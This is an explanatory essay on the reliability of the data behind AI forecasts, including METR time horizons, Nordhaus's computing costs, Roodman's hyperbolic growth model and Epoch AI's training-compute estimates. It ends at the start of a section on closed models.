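# How reliable are the historical datasets behind AI progress forecasts?

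## From old data points to a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes four ways forecasters estimate when such a system might exist: expert surveys, prediction markets, models built around computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends.

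Computing models and trend extrapolations both start from historical data. A forecaster takes a series of dated measurements of one quantity, works out how fast the quantity has been growing, and calculates when it will reach a level that matters. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind such forecasts, Costa (2026) summarizes the method as "select an indicator, estimate its rate of change and solve for a date". The method takes little effort and anyone can check the arithmetic, but anyone who uses it also takes the old measurements on trust.

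### The line and the crossing date

Many of the quantities in AI forecasting have grown exponentially: they double, then double again, over roughly equal stretches of time. Growth of that kind makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis stands for a doubling, it makes a straight line:

log₂ y = a + t/D

Here y is the quantity and t is the time since some starting date. The term log₂ y is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to y, so log₂ 8 is 3. The constant a gives the height of the line at the starting date, and D is the doubling time. To fit the line, a forecaster usually picks the a and D that make the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points as small as possible in total. The next step is to choose a threshold Y and solve for the time at which the line reaches it:

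t = D × (log₂ Y − a)

That time is the crossing date. An invented series with four measurements shows the procedure.

| Start of year | t (years) | y | log₂ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 6 | 128 | 7 |
| 2023 | 7 | 256 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 512 | 9 |

All four points lie on a line with a = 1 and D = 1 year. Suppose the threshold is 8,192, which is 2 doubled twelve times, so log₂ Y is 13. The crossing date is 1 × (13 − 1) = 12 years after the start of 2016, or the start of 2028.

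Real data points scatter around the line, but the steps are the same. The best-known recent case is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Regressing the logarithm of the horizon on release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

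The forecast's threshold is 167 hours, about a month of human work. Reaching it from o3's 110 minutes takes six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which points to the end of 2028. The forecast's central estimate was later, mid-2029, because it was based on the fitted line, and o3 lay above that line.

### Five kinds of series

The oldest series come from economic history and include records of computing costs in past decades and estimates of world output over many centuries. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used computing costs to project when AI developers could afford as much computation as comparisons with the human brain suggest they need. According to Sarma and colleagues, the report's median date was around 2050. David Roodman's 2020 model extrapolated world output.

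A second body of data covers training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI collects estimates of training compute, and its 2023 "Direct Approach" forecast drew on the growth of compute. David Owen in 2024, and Govind Pimpale and colleagues in 2025, used compute and other measures to forecast scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

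Time horizons form their own data series, which many forecasters besides METR have extended. The newest data is what AI companies publish about themselves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended Anthropic's graph of how far AI had automated its research tasks. They wanted to estimate when there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Anthropic's graph gave late 2027, and self-reported gains in labour productivity gave mid-2028.

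### Why the earliest points pull hardest

The invented series has three measurements between 2022 and 2024 and one from 2016. The three recent points hold the right-hand end of the line in place, but its slope depends mostly on the 2016 point, because no nearby points offset its effect. Statisticians call this leverage, and it grows with a point's distance from the average date of the series.

Suppose the 2016 value was really 8 but was recorded as 2. Correcting that one entry and refitting the line lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to about 16.5 and moves the crossing date from the start of 2028 to late 2029. Multiplying the 2022 value by four instead shortens the doubling time only to 11.6 months. Doing the same to the 2024 value shortens it to 10.5 months, because the newest point is also at an end of the series and so has some leverage.

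Real AI data series are often lopsided in this way. Seven of the twelve frontier models (the most capable of their time) behind Kwa and colleagues' trend date from 2024 and early 2025, and the other five date from 2019 through 2023.

Early data points also tend to be the least well documented. People made the original measurements for other purposes, and often nobody measured a system until it was no longer available. By the time METR measured GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions. METR tested the closest available models, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. It also wrote 66 very short tasks, some lasting a second, because its existing tasks could not measure models from before 2023. These fixes are sensible, but the early end of the trend line still depends on stand-in models and a special set of tasks.

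Leaving out the early data points is one way to test how much they matter. Kwa and colleagues found that, on all but the very short tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole period since 2019. They consider the two trends consistent, which is fair given how few models are involved.

Recent records can be weak too. Costa examined 62 systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, whose developers keep the model itself private, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had an estimate. METR's time horizons are also less reliable for recent models, because the best ones now complete most of the tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The title of a November 2026 update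 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". So the weak data are often at the two ends of a series, where leverage is greatest.

### Random, level and slope errors

How much damage an error does depends on its pattern across the series as well as its size.

Random error pushes some points up and others down, regardless of their dates. For example, a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Adding runs, tasks or models reduces this error's effect on the fitted line, and ordinary confidence intervals account for it reasonably well.

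A level error multiplies every point by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays right but the crossing date moves by one doubling time for each factor of two. Large level errors can easily arise. When Kwa and colleagues gave real software problems from their own organisation to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Either group could serve as the human baseline, the measured human performance that gives a task its length, so the choice can change a task's measured length by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend still leads in under a decade to AI agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. This argument is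 sound as long as the factor is the same for old and new models.

If the factor differs between early and late points, the result is a slope error, which changes the doubling time and shifts the forecast date more the further ahead the forecaster extends the line. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

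That is reassuring about the slope, with one exception that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. If METR's stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than typical participants, making the long tasks look shorter than they should. Recent models' horizons depend mostly on long tasks, so those horizons would be too low compared with older models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

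Changing how models are measured partway through a series can also distort its slope. METR revised its task set in early 2026, and Costa compared seven models measured under both versions. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With only seven models, the estimate is rough (the interval runs from just above 2 to about 2.6), but a forecaster who joined old and new values without adjustment would risk introducing a slope error.

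### Origin, accuracy, relevance

The provenance of a data point is the record of who measured or estimated it, how they did so, and through which copies it reached the dataset. Poor provenance is a reason to check a value, but it does not show that the value is wrong. Values with good provenance can also be wrong. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical procedure that had made its published horizons inaccurate, although their origin was never in doubt. METR logged the correction on the same page as the horizons.

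In the opposite case, a figure may well be correct, but outsiders cannot trace it. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw confidential company data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues name that assessment as the biggest influence on their latest forecast. They may be right to rely on it, but the redactions prevent readers from tracing the forecast all the way back to its data.

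Provenance also matters because measurements from one source can share the same error. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative findings came from METR's time-horizon programme. If that programme's procedure is biased, all 52 may share the bias, and averaging them will not remove it.

Relevance is a separate problem, because a series can be perfectly accurate and still measure something that has little to do with the event in the forecast. Moore's law describes a physical quantity, the number of transistors on a chip. By contrast, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and that its usefulness depends on how closely the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for an AI. Reanalysing METR's data, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute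 horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

Naam (2026) raises a stronger challenge to the data's relevance in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons inferred from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If that gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast date, as a level error does. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would affect a forecast of real-world work in the same way as a slope error. However, the internal figures come from the companies themselves, so their provenance is also a concern.

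Cleaning up old data cannot show whether a trend will continue. Extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues note, and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide for when AI will be able to do month-long tasks, but said that most of their real uncertainty lay outside it, in possible changes to the trend and in doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work. Forecasters who accept all the same data can also get different dates by starting their trend lines in different years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

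Bad data and a changing trend can be hard to tell apart. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% interval around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have barely improved on the old one or already passed Cotra's forecast for December.

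## Long historical series of computing costs and world output

Forecasters have used two long historical series to think about AI, one of how much computing a dollar buys and one of world economic output. Near the start of the first is the speed of an office clerk in 1850, and near the start of the second is the number of people alive in 1000 BCE. Nobody can go back and measure either, whereas METR can retest a model when a result looks doubtful, as long as the developer still offers it. The people who compiled the two series had to work from old documents, assumptions and one another's estimates.

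### A clerk as the unit of measurement

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised charts of computing power per dollar that start around 1900. The economist William Nordhaus documented a longer series in detail in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which gathers prices and performance figures for 253 devices. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who, calculating by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

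That unit is based on estimates by Moravec, tests by Nordhaus and a 1909 book from the Burroughs Adding Machine Company. According to Burroughs, a clerk paid eight dollars a week needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. The company sold the machines, so it had a motive to choose a slow clerk for the comparison.

Estimates of the abacus's computing power depend heavily on the user's skill. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion added columns of numbers in 75 seconds on average, against 120 for the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Nordhaus estimates that the champion's abacus had about four and a half times the power of hand calculation. Judging by Japanese licensing exams, though, a user at the lowest grade was only 10% faster than someone working by hand. METR's human baselines also depend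 on the skill of the people measured.

To compare clerks with computers, Nordhaus used a formula of Moravec's:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The top line approximates the information handled in one operation, where word length is the number of binary digits the machine processes at once. The bottom line is the average time per operation, with additions weighted seven times as heavily as multiplications. The clerk's average is about 16 seconds. A clerk has no memory or word length in the computing sense, so someone has to choose values for them. Nordhaus's table of typical characteristics lists hand calculation as having 3.32 bits of memory, the information in a single decimal digit. Many early machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that they used repeated addition instead.

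For later machines, Nordhaus switched to a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, then to millions of instructions per second (MIPS), then to suites of test programs. Each switch could introduce a slope error, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain by having a Dell computer do a trillion additions and a hundred billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. These results are close, but the check covers only arithmetic. The choice of test matters more on broader tasks. Two test suites run on the same 30 personal computers in 1998–1999 showed annual improvements of 38% and 24%.

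Nordhaus also converted each machine's price into a running cost, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of annual use, and added operating costs. Between hand calculation and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion relative to the general price level and 73 trillion relative to wages. Spread over 156 years, this tenfold difference raises the annual rate of improvement only from 19.1% to 20.6%.

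The data are much better sourced after 1945 than before. For the post-war machines, Nordhaus used US Army technical manuals, Knight's studies and an online list kept by John McCallum. For the years before 1940, Nordhaus and Eric Weese of Yale found figures for 32 technologies and considered 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Nordhaus also borrowed Moravec's formula and some of his estimates, so agreement between their series is weaker confirmation than it looks.

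### What the pre-war machines decide

Moravec's and Nordhaus's series disagree about the early years. Moravec (1998), in the book *Robot*, put the gain in calculating speed between 1900 and 1940 at a thousandfold over manual methods. Nordhaus puts it at perhaps tenfold between the skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Over forty years, a thousandfold gain means a doubling every four years and a tenfold gain means one every twelve. Some of the difference may come from comparing different machines, since Nordhaus's chart shows the best pre-war devices at 10 to 100 times hand speed. Even so, Moravec's series shows computing improving quickly from 1900 and then ever faster, while Nordhaus's shows it improving about as slowly as the rest of the economy until a sharp break around 1944.

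Nordhaus's estimate of how fast computing costs have improved depends on the date he gives hand calculation as well as the speed he assumes for it. He dates it to 1850, but people did sums by hand at much the same speed for centuries, so 1900 would be just as defensible. Moving that one point to 1900 raises the average improvement in cost from 19% a year to 28% and cuts the doubling time from 3.6 years to 2.5. The average since 1945 is 45% a year, a doubling time of about a year and a half. This post-war figure is the better one to extrapolate because it doesn't depend on the hand-calculation estimate.

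Moravec's own forecast depends very little on the old data. Moravec started from the retina, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec set the threshold at 100 million MIPS. By Moravec's account, computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. From such trends Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach the threshold in the 2020s. The scaling from retina to brain is the least certain step. If the threshold were ten times too low, the predicted date would be 3.3 years too early at a one-year doubling time and nearly seven years too early at a two-year one. No revision of the 1900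 data would move the date that far, because the forecast extrapolates from the most recent machines.

Cotra's 2020 report also depended on how fast computing would get cheaper after 2020. For that forecast, disagreements between recent price series matter more than the figures for any pre-war machine. From 1969 to 2005, the price of computing power in Nordhaus's data halved about every 1.4 years. The US government's index for computers and peripherals implies a halving every three to four years over almost the same period. A thousandfold price fall takes ten halvings, or about 14 years at Nordhaus's rate and more than 30 at the government's.

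The government index and Nordhaus's series can both be right because they measure the prices of different things. The government index covers whole machines, and in late 2005 the processor accounted for only $218 of the price of an $809 Dell. AI developers also pay for memory, networking and buildings, so the rate at which their costs fall may lie between the two. The gap persists in the more recent data. The government's figures show real prices of personal computers falling by 29% a year from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's show the price of computing power falling by 58% a year from 1990 to 2002. Nordhaus's data stop in 2006, before graphics processors became the standard hardware for training AI, so forecasters today have to take the rate from later records.

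### Growth that reaches infinity

The second long series, world output, matters to AI forecasting because "transformative AI" has been defined by its effect on economic growth. According to Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked (now called Coefficient Giving), Cotra used the term to mean AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times faster than at present. Cotra's colleague David Roodman asked whether economic history gives any reason to expect such growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman fitted a model to gross world product, the combined output of all countries, with some estimates reaching back a million years.

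The model's core is an equation for the growth rate:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, output grows exponentially at a constant rate. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

This is hyperbolic growth, and it behaves very differently from exponential growth. Take B = 1 and suppose the economy needs 1,000 years to double. The next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on. However many doublings follow, they all fit into 2,000 years, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. Solving the equation gives

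y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the current date and t_c is the date of the explosion. A smaller B delays the explosion without preventing it. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, at which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation of this type to 2,000 years of world population, which implied that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had slowed to about 1% a year well before then. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) extended the population series back to one million BCE. Roodman reports that Kremer had no output series that long, so he usually assumed that income per person stayed fixed at a Malthusian level, with any extra output feeding more people rather than making them richer. Kremer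 estimated B at 1.22 using data up to 1960.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, which turns a single explosion date into a probability distribution. The median year depends on which data go in:

| Data after 1950 | Series from 1 million BCE | Series from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2060 | 2073 |
| One value per decade, plus 2019 | 2041 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the version that gives 2047, with a standard error of eight years. In that version, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a prediction of infinite output, which physics rules out. The economy could surge, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by another colleague, uses the model to forecast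 a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043. That growth rate is the top of Cotra's range for transformative AI, though the forecast uses no information about AI.

### Population multiplied by $400

Roodman's table gives world output in 10,000 BCE as $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars. Roodman calculated this by multiplying a population of 4 million by $400, the subsistence income assumed by Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose work dominates this field. Nobody measured or estimated the output directly. Roodman calculated the three earlier values the same way.

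Roodman imputed the missing incomes for 10,000 BCE to 1 CE by letting income per person rise with population until it met Maddison's estimate of $467 for the year 1. In the resulting table, population rises 42-fold over that period and output rises 49-fold. Roodman discloses this method, but the series therefore contains no independent evidence about output before the year 1.

This makes part of the argument circular. The theory holds that output and population drive each other upward. A fit to these early figures cannot test that, because the compiler calculated one from the other, so it can only test whether population grew faster when it was larger. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth (2012)* notes that, in its own model, world output would have grown hyperbolically through population alone, even with income per person held constant.

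Imputation can also reverse the direction of a historical change. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. Roodman's method ties income to population, so world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, a problem he points out.

In 1998, the economist Bradford De Long estimated early incomes by taking the relation between income and population growth in the 19th and early 20th centuries and applying it to prehistory. His incomes rise substantially between the years 1 and 1000, while the estimates Maddison published later fall slightly. AI Impacts reused De Long's series in *Historical economic growth trends* and found that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. De Long's method partly builds that pattern into the early dates, because it assigns higher incomes to periods of faster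 population growth.

Roodman also fitted the model to population alone, which helps in judging how much the circularity affects the explosion date. The median date was 2175, compared with 2047 for output. Before the year 1, the two series are almost the same data in different units, so the difference must come mostly from the last few centuries, when incomes rose steeply and population growth eventually slowed.

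### Where the population figures come from

If early output is really population, its reliability depends on the early population figures. Roodman took the figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), as Kremer had. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had sometimes, though "not often," pulled their numbers out of the sky.

Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that research based on McEvedy and Jones's atlas is unreliable. He writes that for most countries, its figures for years before 1500 are "little more than guesses", as are many later ones. McEvedy and Jones often inferred populations from their view of the local economy, so an economist who uses those populations as a proxy for economic growth is partly measuring their opinions. Roodman's imputation adds a second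 circularity by estimating economic output from population figures that were themselves based on a view of the economy.

The atlas's figures are also heavily rounded. Economists can often correct for the distortion that purely random measurement error causes in a regression, but the standard correction fails here because rounding errors depend on the true value. This could affect research well beyond AI forecasting, since the Long Now Foundation notes that prominent economists such as Daron Acemoğlu and Oded Galor rely heavily on the same estimates.

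Guinnane mainly criticizes the figures for individual countries. There is little reason to expect the errors in different countries to cancel out in the world totals, because the same two people made the guesses by the same methods. Agreement between different authors is also weak evidence of accuracy. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman attributes this to later authors copying or adjusting earlier estimates. One exception is the year 1, for which Roodman's table has 168 million people, whereas Maddison's 2001 estimate was 231 million.

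Copying can also preserve mistakes. In 1984 Kenneth Weiss estimated that the human population between 1 million and 500,000 BCE was 0.5 million. The economist Robin Hanson later preferred this number to the older ones that Kremer used. When Roodman multiplied the area by the population density in Weiss's paper, he got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. Because nobody had clearly improved on the figures Edward Deevey published in 1960, Roodman went back to them, though Hanson had called them "forty year old speculations".

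### One acceleration or several jumps

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questions whether growth accelerated continuously. It may instead have changed in a few episodes, above all the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration in between. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, because forecasters can extrapolate a continuous acceleration to future dates but can't use a history of rare jumps to predict when the next one will come.

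In a comment on the post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel sometimes treats hyperbolic growth as requiring B = 1, when any B above zero leads to an explosion. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but an economy that grew slowly for millennia, jumped once and then grew quickly would also produce a positive B, because growth was slow when the economy was small and fast when it was large. Roodman's formal test rejects growth at a single constant rate, but it does not compare the model with a history of several growth rates, which is the alternative Garfinkel raises.

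The growth rates implied by Roodman's own table give some support to both sides:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000–200 BCE | 0.14% |
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% |
| 1970–2000 | 3.3% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% |

The growth rate rose overall, but it was lower in the twelve centuries after 200 BCE than before, although the economy was larger. It barely changed between 1000 and 1700. Most of the acceleration came between 1700 and 1970, which is consistent with a single industrial jump. A defender of the hyperbolic model can answer that wars, plagues and collapsing empires interrupt any trend, and that the ancient estimates are too uncertain to count against the model, but estimates that uncertain can't support it either.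 *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel on the blog Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

Roodman also argues from theory that models in which population, capital and technology all respond to output naturally produce accelerating growth, and that economists get constant growth only by assuming it. This is a good reason to take acceleration seriously, but it is not evidence about when growth will next speed up.

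Dropping the three values from before 10,000 BCE has little effect on Roodman's dates. The median moves from 2041 to 2047 with one value per decade after 1950, and from 2060 to 2073 with yearly values. Switching between decade and yearly values, in the best-measured part of the record, moves the median more, by 19 years with the three early values and 26 without them. However, including the early values along with yearly data after 1950 gives a 98% chance that the economy would never have taken off from its starting level, while takeoff was practically certain in Roodman's preferred version, which excludes them.

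Errors in the remaining ancient figures also move the date only slightly if they all run in the same direction. Roodman scaled the whole series down, by a factor of 2.7 at the ancient end and almost nothing at the modern end, and got 2050. Scaling it up by the same factors gave 2043. World output has doubled more than 15 times since 10,000 BCE, so an error of one or two doublings at the start barely changes the slope of the curve. This test does not cover errors that differ from one ancient date to the next, which could create or hide the slow and fast periods at issue in the dispute with Garfinkel.

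All of Roodman's reported fits for world output start in 10,000 BCE or earlier. Roodman also refit the model at successive dates, using only the observations up to each date, and the fit often failed for dates before about 1500. This undercuts the popular claim, made in Slate Star Codex's *1960*, that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth in the early 21st century.

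The recent data are the more serious problem for the forecast. With output at its 2019 level, Roodman's preferred equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but the economy grew by 2.9% that year. Roodman found that growth has increasingly fallen short of the model's predictions since 1960. In the data since 1950, growth slows from 4.9% a year before 1970 to 3.7% after 2000, and a forecast based only on those data would give no explosion date.

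## Estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency

The main record of training compute changes almost every day, unlike the finished series that Nordhaus and Roodman each published. It began as the dataset for *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues gathered figures for more than 120 models going back to the early 1950s. Epoch AI has added to it ever since. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Records* page listed 3,731 models, 1,429 of them with a figure for training compute.

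Some of the training compute figures come directly from the developers. Epoch AI's staff estimated many of the others, in some cases decades after the training run, from information the developers had published.

### Which models get in

The database includes only models that can learn, have reliable documentation, and were actually trained. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, SNARC, a learning machine from 1952, is included even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on similar machines is excluded because it reports no experiment.

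Epoch AI marks some models as notable and recommends this subset for analysis on its *Downloads* page. A model can qualify by having more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result of its day on a recognised task, or historical importance. It can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices or 1% of the cost of the most expensive run so far, whichever is higher. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

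These rules have changed. In early 2024 a model needed only 1,000 citations to qualify, and Epoch AI's main database page still gave that number in July 2026. In June 2026, the documentation defined a "frontier" model as one of the ten with the most training compute when it was released, but by November the definition covered only the top five. Two analysts who download the frontier file a few months apart may therefore fit trends to different sets of models, even if no individual number has changed.

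### Two ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a publication gives enough detail. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page does this for the original Transformer, the 2017 Google translation model whose design most language models now follow. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the main stack of layers needs about 250 million operations and the final layer about 60 million, or 310 million in all. Training takes three times as many, because after each forward pass the model makes a backward pass to work out how to adjust itself, and the backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic. Google's researchers trained the model on 25,000 tokens at a time and did this 300,000 times:

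3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The table of models that Epoch AI published with an analysis of training clusters gives 7.4 × 10¹⁸, which is 6% more.

Analysts often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For the Transformer, which has 213 million parameters, this formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than a third above the layer-by-layer count. The formula's result is too high because it counts the parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, and table lookups take almost no arithmetic. In much larger models, those tables hold a small share of the parameters, so the formula works well.

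The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run actually achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. For iGPT-L, one version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%:

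2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

With a utilisation of 50%, the answer would be 1.35 × 10²².

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, a 2023 language model, for Epoch AI to estimate its training compute with both methods. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³, and the figure in the database lies between the two. The estimates agree well, but the hardware estimate assumes 40% utilisation. At 30%, it would have been 5.8 × 10²³.

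When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its training hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score across models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate how much compute the model would have needed to get its scores.

### What the confidence grades mean

Each record carries a grade, which Epoch AI defines as a 90% interval:

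| Grade | Range around the recorded value | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the value, or only utilisation had to be assumed |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | The number format or use of special hardware is unclear |
| Speculative | a factor of about 31 | Training time and hardware are largely guesswork |

GPT-4 falls into the last group because its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, the grade means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³, about twice the figure for GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, which is more than the largest training run on record. The reports about GPT-4 probably narrow this range, since the grade applies to a whole class of estimates and some have better evidence than others.

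The number of records with each grade is a poor measure of the quality of the compute figures. The grade covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size together and reflects the least certain of the three. It also applies to records with no compute figure. In November 2026, 95% of records had an entry in the grade column, but only 38% had a compute figure.

The grades are also older than their current definitions. In early 2024, the *Epoch Database Guide* used "Confident" for estimates that required no significant assumptions and "Speculative" for those that required several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI added the numerical intervals in June 2024. The intervals for compute are based on judgement about how far off each assumption could be. Epoch AI has measured the error rate for one minor field, number format, where an automated system got 4% of 192 test cases wrong.

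### Old models and later fame

In June 2026, the database had only 215 models from before 2010, compared with 3,306 from 2010 onward. Epoch AI's table for the training-cluster analysis lists 123 of the early models. Of these, 62 have a compute figure, and only 11 of those date from before 1980.

The first system with a training compute figure in Epoch AI's table is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze at Bell Laboratories in 1950. The table gives it 40 FLOP, but Theseus and some later systems did no floating-point arithmetic. When an old system used integer arithmetic, Epoch AI counts the integer operations and records them in the same column.

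Mixing units like this is a smaller problem than it sounds. Recent estimates also mix units, because Epoch AI counts each operation once regardless of its precision, and developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019 but often use 16-bit numbers now. Counting each 16-bit operation as half an operation would remove one doubling from recent values. There were about 30 doublings between AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, and xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, so the growth rate would hardly change.

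The choice of old models matters more. For the years before 2010, Epoch AI did not search systematically and relied mainly on textbooks and reviews. Textbooks cover the work that later turned out to be important. Epoch AI acknowledges in its rules that many breakthroughs in neural networks performed worse than rival methods when they were new. The early sample therefore favours the predecessors of today's AI, which often ran on small machines, over the largest computing jobs of the time.

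This leaves a lot of room for chance, because training compute can differ enormously between models from the same year. ADALINE and a version of the perceptron, both neural networks from 1960, are recorded at 6,600 and 720 million FLOP. That difference is much larger than the error allowed for even an estimate graded "speculative". SB-LM, a 2007 language model that ran on 1,500 processors, is recorded at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times the figure for AlexNet five years later. If Epoch AI has missed other large early systems that later work didn't build on, its frontier series starts too low and overstates growth.

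Epoch AI is still collecting data. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student analysis of the March version of the data file, counted 204 models from before 2010. By June, Epoch AI had 215.

### Closed models

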